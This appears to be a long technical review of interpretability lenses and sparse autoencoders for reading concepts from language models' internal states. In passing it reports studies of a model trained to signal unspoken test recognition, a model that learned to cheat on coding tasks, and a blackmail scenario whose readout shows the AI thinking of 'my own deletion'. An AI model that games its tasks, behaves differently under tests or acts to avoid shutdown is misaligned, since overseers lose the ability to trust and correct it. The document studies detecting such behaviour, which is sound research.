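If a readout shows the tokens "prompt" and "injection", the model might have one representation of prompt injection that lies close to both tokens, or it might represent the two ideas separately. To find out which, researchers could estimate a direction for the attack from texts that describe it in other words, then remove that direction. If the model stopped recognising such attacks but could still discuss medical injections and writing prompts, a single representation would be the better explanation.

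Readers also complete word fragments. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues print the fragment "black" as "black[mail]". "Blackmail" is a sensible guess next to "leverage" and "scandal", but anyone who knows the scenario will expect that word. A fairer test would be to have people who hadn't seen the transcript complete the fragment.

Sometimes the model does represent a word fragment. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the features of transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP. Each feature has one direction for what it reads and another for what it writes. One feature reads words for "love" in several languages, along with common French words, and writes "am" in several scripts. This "am" is the start of "amour", though alone it looks like an English verb. The model has to produce the start of the word first, so the fragment correctly describes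 what the feature writes. Where both are available, comparing what a feature reads with what it writes is a good check.

### Variants that inflate a count

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by adding them one at a time to an approximation of the model's state. They stopped when another vector improved the approximation less than a random direction would. The median was about 25 vectors in the layers where the lens works well. Dehaene and colleagues, commenting as neuroscientists, compared this number with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. They suspected the method inflates the count, because it counts output tokens and several tokens can describe one object.

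A later experiment used lists of 80 words. At each comma, the researchers checked which list words were among the top 25 tokens at any layer in the same range. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were in the top 25, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared there after the first few words, including words the model hadn't reached yet.

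The 25 concepts don't simply reduce to six, because the first number counts all active vectors, while the second counts only words from the list and leaves out anything else the model represents. The animal lists are clearer evidence of inflation, because a model can't be remembering words it hasn't read. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category through the vectors for its members.

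The lens may contribute to this effect. If the vectors for different animals are similar, a single "animal" direction in the model's state would raise all their scores, even if the model represented no individual animal. Researchers could subtract what the animal vectors have in common and check whether the animals the lens reported still stand out.

Variants of a word cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The 28 tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used as signs that a model recognized a test come from only about 15 word families, with four entries each for "experiment" and "simulation". They also counted tokens such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly", with their variants, in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The totals probably exaggerate how many separate ideas about deception the model had. But a baseline model scored close to zero with the same list, so counting variants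 doesn't fully explain the difference between the models.

### The researcher's choice of words

Changing the word list can change the result even when the model's states stay the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a Qwen model trained to put "§" in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in words. The sign gave the researchers a label to check other methods against.

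Researchers applied the J-lens just before the model began to reason. A score based on Anthropic's word list predicted the sign with a median AUROC of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, barely better than guessing. A score that used a longer list and subtracted the score for words about real-world use reached 0.717.

The two scores used the same states, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring. It doesn't show how much the longer list helped, because the subtraction also changed. The second score was the best of 22 versions, so its lead may be partly luck. In one of the four sets, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a high score there doesn't necessarily mean the model recognized a test. Choosing the words on one set of prompts and testing them on others would give a fairer comparison.

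### One token with several meanings

A token can be a complete word and still be ambiguous. "Bug" has one column in the output matrix W, whether it means an insect or a software fault, so a high score for "bug" doesn't reveal which meaning the model has in mind. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, split these columns into smaller parts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on W itself, so that

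column for a token ≈ shared offset + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction that many tokens can share, which they call a readout feature, and each z is the amount of that feature in the token's column. A token's score is the product of its column and the state h that the lens passes to W. The score therefore splits into one contribution per feature, plus the offset and an error term:

contribution of feature i = zᵢ × (h · dᵢ)

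Suppose the vector for "bug" includes a software feature and an insect feature, each with weight 2. If a model state has a dot product of 3 with the software direction and 0 with the insect direction, the features contribute 6 and 0 to the score for "bug". In a text about insects, they might contribute 0 and 6. The total is 6 in both cases, but the separate contributions distinguish the two meanings.

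In Qwen3.5-2B, the leading contributions to "bug" in a software context came from features for defects, crashes and debugging. In an insect context, they came from features whose top tokens included "mosquito", "bee" and "beetle". The researchers compared "bug" with "insect" in the software context and with "error" in the insect context, which helped bring out the relevant meaning.

A test on 20 ambiguous words is more convincing. In three models, a few features per meaning identified the right meaning 80–92% of the time, compared with about 41% when the researchers shuffled the labels. A simple classifier that used the whole state did better, at 92–97%. The states clearly differ between meanings, so the ambiguity comes from the readout.

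The features also have weaknesses as units. When He and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, the directions were usually quite different, although the groups of tokens behind them overlapped much more than chance. People also name each feature from its top tokens, so the tokenizer still influences the labels.

### "Doubled" and the missing name for adding seven

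The available names can also shape an explanation of how a model reaches its answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal parts influenced which others. The named parts of the graph were J-lens vectors, and whatever the selected vectors didn't capture at each layer and position went into an unnamed remainder.

The graph contained the correct intermediate results, 21 and then 42, followed by the correct answer, 49. It also contained "doubled", which fed into 42. When the researchers swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the model answered 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. They propose that the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation, doubling.

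The swap is good evidence that this direction affects the calculation, but weaker evidence that "doubled" is the right name for it. The graph never included the number 2 as a named part. The direction might represent "the multiplier is 2", with "doubled" as the closest word on the list, and swapping it for "tripled" would have the same effect either way.

The graph had no part named for the 7 either. The 7's influence came through the remainder, and swapping the vector for 7 raised the probability of the matching answer without making it the model's first choice. Gurnee and colleagues suggest as "one possibility" that the model had also partly merged the plus sign and the 7, and that the lens couldn't show this because no single token means "add seven".

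This is a conjecture, and the first addition gives reason for caution. Swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, and the researchers conclude that the model adds these numbers outside the J-space. The final addition may also happen mostly outside it, in which case a name for "add seven" wouldn't help. Either way, most of the influence on the answer came through the unnamed remainder.

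A better test would keep the operation the same and vary whether it has a name. English has common words for multiplying by two and three, but not by seven. Researchers could estimate a direction for each multiplier by averaging the model's states over many sums, without using the lens. If all three directions changed the answer equally well but the graph showed only "doubled" and "tripled", the vocabulary would explain why multiplying by seven was missing.

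Gurnee and colleagues have already used such averages for the intermediate results in Opus 4.5. Changing 21 altered the answer about 71% of the way through the model, and changing 42 did so at about 79%. The numbers appeared in the J-lens at the same layers, so the lens seems to show correctly when the model computes them.

Even the named numbers needed interpretation. The researchers grouped "twent", 26 and 29 under 21, and suggest that the method picks up near misses while a concept is still forming. But their work also describes features in an earlier model that write approximate sums, so "26" and "29" could be the nearest tokens to a real estimate of "somewhere in the twenties". Testing whether these vectors respond to the sum's approximate size, even when its exact value changes, would help separate the two explanations.

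### The language of the readout

The Chinese phrases in Nanda's readouts from Qwen on English poems may have appeared only because Qwen's vocabulary has no single tokens for the English equivalents, so they don't necessarily show that the model thinks about the poems in Chinese. Giving an English phrase such as "what does it mean" its own entry in the readout vocabulary would be a useful check, because the readout could then show either version.

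The text used to build a lens can also affect the language of its readout. He and colleagues built one J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B from 100 English texts and another from 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same internal states. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned the Chinese word for London. Gurnee and colleagues had found English tokens in the readout for a Chinese prompt asking for an antonym, and took them as a sign that the model was working in English. When He and colleagues tried that prompt, the English lens returned "large" and "big", and the Chinese lens returned Chinese words with the same meanings.

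In the first version of the study, the two lenses returned tokens in different scripts for 39 of 80 prompts. Small text samples don't seem to explain this, because the number fell only to 33 with three times as much text. Lenses can also differ when their languages share a script, as those built from English and German gave different top tokens for 73 of 90 prompts. In the revised version, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer, whereas two lenses built from different texts in the same language, added as a control, did so for only 1–10%.

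He and colleagues also asked whether the different tokens shared a readout feature. In the first version, the same feature made the largest contribution under both lenses for 77 of 80 prompts. But a prompt counted as a match if this happened in only two of four layers, and many prompts produced tokens in the same script under both lenses. The revised figures are much lower, with the lenses sharing a dominant feature for 26–75% of prompts, depending on the layer, and in only 44% of the cases where their tokens differed. In Ministral-3-8B, another open model, the figure for differing tokens was about 60%.

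There is strong evidence that the fitting text affects the reported language, but the evidence for a stable underlying feature is mixed. He and colleagues present their features as independent of any corpus, but their training procedure used English Wikipedia text to decide which tokens to emphasise. That weighting can't explain why the two lenses disagree, since both use the same features, but it could affect which features the method finds. A shared feature also doesn't show which language the model works in, since it may only mean that "London" and its Chinese translation have similar columns in W.

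The logit lens needs no fitting, so it avoids the problem of fitting text, but its tokens can still be hard to assign to a language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used it to study models that reason in Japanese. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so the researchers could only distinguish English tokens from non-English ones. A rise in "non-English" tokens could therefore come from Japanese or Chinese.

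*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) deals with this by counting tokens in three ways: by script, by characters found in only one of two related languages, and by common English words such as "the". With English as the source and Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, the probability of common English words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. With Russian as the target, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5–10% until layer 23 and reached 97% by layer 33.

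The researchers then used activation patching on the same prompts. The results mostly matched the token readout, with English and the Latin alphabet emerging at layer 16 and the other scripts at layer 24. This is better evidence for an English default inside the model than the token readout alone. But the source text is English, so some of the English could be left over from the input. Russian-to-Chinese prompts would be a better test, because any English in the middle layers would have to come from the model.

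## How can a lens name concepts longer than one token?

A lens would need a vector for the whole phrase to return "black hole". The obvious method, adding or averaging the J-lens vectors for "black" and "hole", ignores order. Gong and colleagues point out that "hole black" would get the same vector. Sometimes both orders are real words. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google's Gemma 2 models build the English "admit" from "ad" + "mit" and the Spanish "mitad" ("half") from "mit" + "ad". A sum also responds to each part separately, so a text about a black coat with a hole in it might score as highly as one about astronomy.

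Another approach is to repeat the J-lens calculation for the phrase, by working out how a small change to a state affects the probability of saying it. That probability is a product:

P(black hole) = P(black) × P(hole, given that "black" is already in the text)

The second factor depends on text that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have to sample or supply "black" before they can calculate a gradient, as Gurnee and colleagues explain in an appendix to their J-lens paper. Once "black" is in the text, it may also account for much of the probability of "hole", so the original state may contribute little.

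### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues' first solution, the template lens, uses examples of a model that is about to say a given word. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead naturally to each word without containing it. A passage for "photosynthesis" might end with "Plants turn sunlight into sugar through". They ran the model on the passages and averaged its vectors at the last position, which gives μ_w for the word w. The template is

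t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the average over the other words, Σ is the covariance of the vectors and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting μ removes what the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight of directions in which the vectors vary a lot. Suppose the "photosynthesis" passages differ from the average by 2 in each of two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 4 and 1. Ignoring λ, the template is 0.5 in the first direction and 2 in the second. A state's score for the word is its dot product with the template.

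If the model's vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, this would be approximately the average gradient of the probability that the model outputs w, by Stein's lemma. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution isn't exactly Gaussian.

In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens returned "black" and "ext", while the template lens returned "blackmail". Templates also work for interventions. The model correctly gave "Russian" as the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and replacing the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" couldn't produce this change. Across 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps worked much less well for multi-token words than for single-token ones, while template swaps worked about equally well for both.

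Gurnee and colleagues also report several flaws in the template lens. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers where it should show an intermediate step. When the model's next word was on the list, it appeared in the top ten at the final layer only 67% of the time. A few words came up in many readouts where they seemed irrelevant, and the researchers removed them from the list. Each new word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to think of it first.

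A developer has repeated the method on a small scale with an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. ec75hash (2026), in *Template lens*, built templates for 12 words and tested them on new passages, with these results at layer 60:

| Tokens in the word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens ranks the right word first of 12 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| J-lens has the word's first token in its top ten | 92% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

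Only the trends are comparable, because the J-lens had 248,320 candidate tokens and only two of the words had four tokens. A larger set of 175 words, more than half of them about deception or honesty, was harder. The right word came first 31% of the time, and the template for "bluff" responded to "cliff". For single-token words, the median cosine similarity between a template and the matching J-lens vector was only 0.115, so the approximation based on Stein's lemma seems loose.

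The public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template lens for the same model with 13,731 words and phrases, such as "ice cream" and "what this means". The second phrase could help test Nanda's suspicion that models represent such phrases even when only the Chinese version has its own token.

### The oracle lens

Nobody can list every phrase in advance, so Gurnee and colleagues also built an oracle lens, which writes its own phrases. It requires two additional trained models:

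1. The first model, the reconstructor, learns to turn any phrase into a vector. Its training data are templates for phrases taken from Claude's answers.
2. The researchers use these phrase vectors to break stored states down into a few phrases each.
3. The second model, the oracle, learns from these examples to propose phrases for a state.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the oracle for phrases whose vectors add up to something close to the state.

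In symbols, the last step looks for

state ≈ c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …, with no negative c

where each r is the reconstructor's vector for one phrase. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases account for 31% of the variance in the model's states on average, after the same rescaling by covariance as in the template lens.

The phrases can be much more specific than single tokens. When a user described an overdose of acetaminophen, the readout at the start of the next message included "this dosage be toxic". Before the final line of a faulty program, it included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of the coming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar markers, they often look like comments on the situation. In the blackmail scenario, an email announces that the AI system will be wiped, and the readout at the email's timestamp was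 "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". Text sampled from the model at the same point contained nothing similar.

The difference between positions probably comes from the states themselves, because the training reward treated all positions alike. The exact wording is less certain to reflect the states, because the reconstructor might give almost the same vector to "the system's deletion" as to "my own deletion". If so, the first-person form would be little evidence of how the model represents itself. Researchers could check this by replacing "my own" with "the system's" and testing whether the phrases reconstruct the state just as well.

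The oracle lens also takes a lot of computation to prepare. Gong and colleagues estimate that a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B requires 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. A template lens for 52 layers takes 20 to 30 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for writing the passages.

### How Concept Lens works

Gong and colleagues designed Concept Lens to avoid both the fixed list and the expensive training. (It is unrelated to the concept lens that Feucht and colleagues built from attention heads.) Their main example is an unfinished sentence that asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model presumably has to think of a black hole to get there. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens then works in three steps:

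1. It proposes candidates. The model receives the original sentence and a prompt to name a concept, with a highly ranked token such as "black" already filled in as the first token. It completes the name, using at most four tokens in total. The method tries up to 60 first tokens from the top 100 and keeps at most 25 candidates.
2. It derives a vector for each candidate. The model reads an instruction to remember "black hole", followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The method takes the vectors at that sentence, subtracts the average for other concepts at the same positions and combines the results into one vector, v.
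3. It scores each candidate by how well v matches the original state h.

When v and h come from the same layer, the score is

score = unit(LayerNorm(J v)) · LayerNorm(J h)

where J is the J-lens matrix and "unit" rescales a vector to length 1. For a different layer, the method first finds a vector there that has nearly the same estimated effect on the final layer as v. Single tokens receive the same kind of score, so "black hole" and "black" compete in one ranking. How likely the model was to propose a candidate has no influence on the score.

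To check the second step, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, as in "air" + "port". They derived a vector from the two pieces and ranked the 500 words' own J-lens vectors by similarity to it. The original word ranked first 98.0–99.8% of the time, compared with 29–58% when they used only the first piece's vector and 23–67% when they averaged the vectors of both pieces.

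These results are excellent, but the task favoured the method because models can usually rebuild familiar words from unfamiliar splits, and these words have their own tokens. A phrase such as "black hole" has no J-lens vector to compare against, so the test can't show directly that the method derives the right vector for it.

Preparation takes at most about 0.1 A100-hours for all 52 layers of Qwen3.6-27B if a J-lens already exists. Each readout takes about four seconds, compared with half a second for the template lens.

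### Results on 2,400 prompts

Gong and colleagues tested the whole method on 2,400 incomplete sentences like the one about black holes, each requiring an unstated concept of two to four tokens. They combined Concept Lens with either the J-lens or a newer alternative, the R-lens.

In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that the J-lens gives poor readouts in early layers because errors build up as its calculation works backwards from the final layer. They changed three rules in that calculation, without changing what the model itself computes. The R-lens treats the divisor in the model's rescaling step as a constant, does the same with the nonlinear factor in each MLP, and splits the credit equally when an MLP multiplies two signals together.

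For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. In nearly every model, removing the R-lens vectors for intermediate concepts reduced accuracy on 30 test questions more than removing the J-lens vectors did. The J-lens's nonsensical early readouts therefore seem to be partly caused by its formula. However, the R-lens's readouts were no better than the J-lens's in the smallest models, and by itself the R-lens still returns only single tokens.

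The table shows how often each method ranked the unspoken concept in its top ten at any layer in a range chosen beforehand. For the last two columns, the researchers added the right concept to the candidates.

| Model | Template lens | Concept Lens, J-lens | Concept Lens, R-lens | J-lens, concept supplied | R-lens, concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9% | 44.3% | 61.9% | 91.9% | 95.9% |
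| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 37.4% | 52.6% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.9% | 23.1% | 40.3% | 80.2% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5% | 46.5% | 61.8% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| Average | 21.7% | 36.6% | 54.5% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

The template lens did worse mainly because its list covered only 25.7% of the concepts, even though Gong and colleagues gave it 38,400 entries, three times as many as in Gurnee and colleagues' version. When the right concept was on the list, the template lens ranked it in the top ten 77–91% of the time. When Concept Lens with the J-lens had proposed the right concept, it did about as well, at 76–93%, although the two ranges come from different sets of prompts.

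The last two columns show that Concept Lens usually fails by not proposing the right concept, rather than by ranking it badly. The template lens reached 68–81% when the researchers supplied the concept. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the template lens ranked the concept against the tokens and 38,400 other entries, while Concept Lens ranked it against the tokens and at most 25 other candidates.

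Results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of the sentences as questions or instructions that ended with "Please provide only the answer:". On these prompts, Concept Lens with the J-lens found the concept in at most 4.2% of cases in Qwen3-14B, and in 43–56% of cases in Gemma-3-12B, depending on the wording. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the concept with these prompts. Alternatively, it may form the concept earlier in the text. ec75hash found that template readouts just before an answer showed nothing, although the same concepts were clear at the words that implied them.

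A direct comparison with the oracle lens is largely inconclusive. A public oracle lens was available for only one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the layers where Concept Lens works well. At that layer, the oracle lens mentioned the right concept for 2.2% of the prompts, compared with 1.1% for Concept Lens with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens.

### Is Concept Lens guessing from the prompt?

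The model sees the whole sentence when it proposes concepts, so it can infer some of them without access to the internal state. For example, any capable language model can infer "black hole" from a description of an object whose gravity traps light. Given the sentence and the correct first token, the models completed the concept's name 89.9% of the time.

Gong and colleagues tested how much the text contributes by leaving out the first-token clue and letting the model propose concepts from the text alone. With R-lens scoring, the right concept still reached the top ten for 41–55% of the prompts (47% on average), compared with 54.5% for the full method. In Qwen3.6-27B, leaving out the clue raised the figure from 40.3% to 52.8%. Most of the successful proposals could therefore have come from the text.

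Gong and colleagues also compared the R-lens score with guessing from the text. They had the model propose candidate concepts from the text, then ranked them by R-lens score and by their probability as a continuation of the text. The score put the right concept in the top ten 85–98% of the time, and the probability did so 71–88% of the time, but the difference was less than four percentage points in three of the five models. The comparison also favored the score, because it counted the best result from many layers, while the probability gave only one ranking.

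Two tests by Gong and colleagues give better evidence that the score responds to the internal state. In the first, they kept the candidates and their vectors fixed but replaced the state with one from a paired sentence about a different concept. The share of right concepts in the top ten candidates fell from 61–88% to 1–11%. The second test used 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, so the first token alone can't distinguish them. The right concept scored higher for both sentences in 19 to 26 of these pairs, depending on the model, compared with about nine expected from guessing.

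These tests rule out the simplest objection, that the score just repeats the model's guess from the text. But the state also contains information about the text, so a state that represents gravity, light and astronomy might match "black hole" better than it matches an unrelated concept, even if the model never identified the object. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent the concept a sentence implies.

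Sentences that the model completes incorrectly could help separate the explanations. Suppose a sentence describes one composer, but the model gives the nationality of another. A method that relies on the text should name the composer described, whereas one that reads the model's intermediate step should name the other composer.

Concepts that the text doesn't suggest are the more serious problem for monitoring. If a model has a plan unrelated to the visible conversation, the proposal step may never produce a name for it unless the name's first token ranks highly in the underlying lens. The scoring step can select only from the proposed names.

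### Swapping whole concepts

Gong and colleagues also tested whether their vectors affect the model's answers. They removed the vector for one concept from the model's states, added the vector for its partner, and checked the ten most likely answers. They counted a swap as clean if the partner's answer entered this list and the original answer left it.

Concept Lens produced clean swaps in 16–59% of 2,400 trials, depending on the model and the underlying lens. Using random directions, or removing the original concept without adding another, produced clean swaps less than 2% of the time. The template lens produced them 1–10% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues had found that template swaps worked about as well as J-lens swaps for single-token words, so the template lens's poor result here may partly reflect the models or the procedure.

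The vectors clearly influence the answer, but perhaps not through the intended step. Adding "black hole" could make "event horizon" more likely simply because the two phrases often occur together. The evidence would be more convincing if one swap gave the right answer to several questions about the same concept, as Gurnee and colleagues' country swaps did.

### Keeping the tokens in order

Valois and colleagues avoid the problem with addition by not combining the tokens at all. They represent a word as a frame, which is an ordered list of its tokens' vectors from the output matrix W. To compare two words, they match the first vector with the first, the second with the second and so on:

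similarity = (a₁ · b₁ + a₂ · b₂ + …) / √(number of tokens in A × number in B)

The vectors have length 1, and the dot product includes a correction for their covariance. If "ad" and "mit" have a dot product of 0.1, then "admit" and "mitad" have a similarity of (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, although the sums of their token vectors are identical. Matching tokens by position also causes problems when related words are in different positions. When "hole" is compared with "black hole", the rule matches "hole" with "black" and ignores the "hole" they share.

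A concept is then the average frame of the words that express it. Valois and colleagues take these words from WordNet, a database of word meanings in many languages, which gives them more than 100,000 concepts. Their main evidence is that more than 99% of words have linearly independent token vectors, meaning that no vector in a word's list is a combination of the others. This evidence is weak, because a few random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would nearly always be linearly independent too. They also found that words resemble the concepts they belong to, but some resemblance is inevitable because each concept is an average of those same words.

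Valois and colleagues use frames mainly to steer what a model writes. At each step, they take the model's few most likely next tokens and choose the one that best matches a concept. They measured steering systematically for only one concept, the difference between "woman" and "man", and found that Llama 3.1 was easier to steer in Hindi and Thai than in the other languages they tried. A later version, *The Frame Representation Hypothesis*, adds Qwen-2-VL, a model that also processes images.

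Frames have a basic limitation as a readout vocabulary. In Llama-2-7b, the frame for "northeastern" would consist of the output vectors for the word's four tokens and contain nothing of the model's representation of the whole word. "Cardinals" would likewise have one frame for all three of its meanings.

### Letting the model write out a name

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, have the model write out a name from its own internal state. Their Entity Lens feeds the vector at the name's last token back into the model in place of an ordinary input, along with a second vector trained to make the model produce the name. Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test is similar but uses a written instruction instead of a trained vector.

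The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly from this one vector. They reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, even though Morand and colleagues trained new vectors for that task. This supports the view that models combine the tokens of a name into a unit. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its length in tokens. When the model could also see the original text, it reproduced 93% of names, so one vector often contains enough information to find a name in the text but not enough to spell it.

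Averaging token vectors gave mixed results. The average of a name's input embeddings allowed the model to reproduce 51% of names, compared with 33% for the last token's embedding alone, but it didn't preserve the order of the tokens, and one result was "YALIT" instead of "ITALY". In the middle layers, averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to reproduce but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country, so the best vector for spelling a name may not be the best one for representing its meaning.

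The method can work well as a lens. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it returned "Paris" at "Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark" in late layers of Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. But Morand and colleagues trained it only on names, and it returns a name-like phrase even when there is nothing to name. At the embedding layer, it returned "U.S. News & World Report" for the word "The". It also gives only one answer for each state, so a reader can't see whether another name came close.

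### Adding concepts during training

The other methods look for names after a model has learned to predict tokens. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) instead changes what the model learns. Normally, if a text says "practice the following sun safety", training treats "protection" as a wrong prediction for the last word, although it would mean almost the same thing. Zheng and Shani used language models and WordNet to find words that can replace each other in context, and grouped them into 9,061 concepts, one of which contains "safety", "protection" and "security".

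During training, they convert the model's token probabilities into concept probabilities:

P(concept) = sum of P(token) / (number of concepts the token belongs to)

A concept's probability is the sum of contributions from all its tokens, where each token contributes its probability divided by the number of concepts it belongs to. Before training, a small Llama model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32.1% each. "Safety" belongs to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22, so they contribute 3.6 and 1.5 percentage points to the concept they share. Training then rewards the model for giving more probability to the right concept, in addition to the usual reward for predicting the right token.

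Zheng and Shani applied this to nine models with one to eight billion parameters. On new text, at positions with a concept target, the models gave the actual word 2.6 to 3.8 times as much probability as models given the same amount of ordinary training. Scores on science questions rose by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, but predictions across all tokens became slightly worse. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the concepts, because a version that put the extra reward on the actual word alone did about as well on the practical tasks, though it gave less probability to synonyms.

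So far, Conceptizer doesn't solve the problem of long names. It groups many words under one concept, but the target word and at least one synonym must be single tokens, and the method drops synonyms that the tokenizer splits. As a result, only 0.15–0.24% of training positions have a concept target. The method also mismatches tokens and concepts, because it counts a token as a member of a concept even if the token is only the start of one of the concept's words. For example, the token "safety" belongs to a concept that contains "safetylines" but not "safety" itself.

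The formula could still be useful for reading a model. It could be applied to the token probabilities from a lens, where it would combine synonyms into one entry and leave fewer near-duplicates in the readout. Zheng and Shani didn't test this, nor did they test whether their training makes a model's intermediate states easier to interpret.

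## Do learned features or free text give better units?

A lens can return only names from a list that a person or a program has proposed. Researchers can do without a list in two ways. One is to train a second network to find its own units in the model's states, and then to name those units. The other is to train a language model to describe a state in ordinary sentences.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

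A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. For a state x, the SAE calculates

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The list f has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the active features. Training minimises

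loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them.

The formula does not involve the tokenizer, so a feature can correspond to a phrase, a topic or a grammatical property. Once the features are learned, a researcher or a language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and writes a label. The label can be any length, but it is a guess based on those passages.

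### Splitting and absorption

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger one often splits a broad feature into narrower ones. A feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B that has separate features for tokens starting with capital "L" and small "l". Splits like this do little harm, because a researcher can easily find both features.

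Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that responded to most tokens starting with "S" but not to "short". A feature for the word "short" represented its first letter instead. This feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the right first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

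This happens because training penalises the sum of the feature activations. Suppose "short" requires two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the word and one for its first letter. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, incur a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between those directions needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, to produce the same state. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short".

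Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might stay off in the cases that a more specific feature covers.

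### Larger dictionaries find different units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough dictionary would reveal a model's true units, as some researchers had hoped. The paper calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. The tests mainly used GPT-2, with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

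One study compared two dictionaries by adding features from the larger one to the smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If a feature lowered the error, it supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raised the error, it duplicated information already there, so it had to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the study used the similarity between feature directions to predict whether a feature should be added or swapped in.

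Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these responds to "make sure", a two-word phrase that a single-token lens cannot return. On text that activated this feature, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary had evidently missed information that this feature captures, and its other features couldn't fully make up for the gap.

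Leask and colleagues then asked whether features in large dictionaries can be broken down. They trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary instead of on the model's states. The meta-SAE described each direction with about four parts on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with "E". Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled features from a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's states.

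The penalty also produces combined features. A small dictionary can describe shapes in three colours and three forms with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time, which looks more detailed but adds no information.

The evidence that small dictionaries miss features is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain compound features. The meta-SAE's parts explain only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" also fit Max Planck, so the unexplained variance may include whatever makes the feature specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE has its own sparsity penalty, so its parts need not be basic units either. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes for each task.

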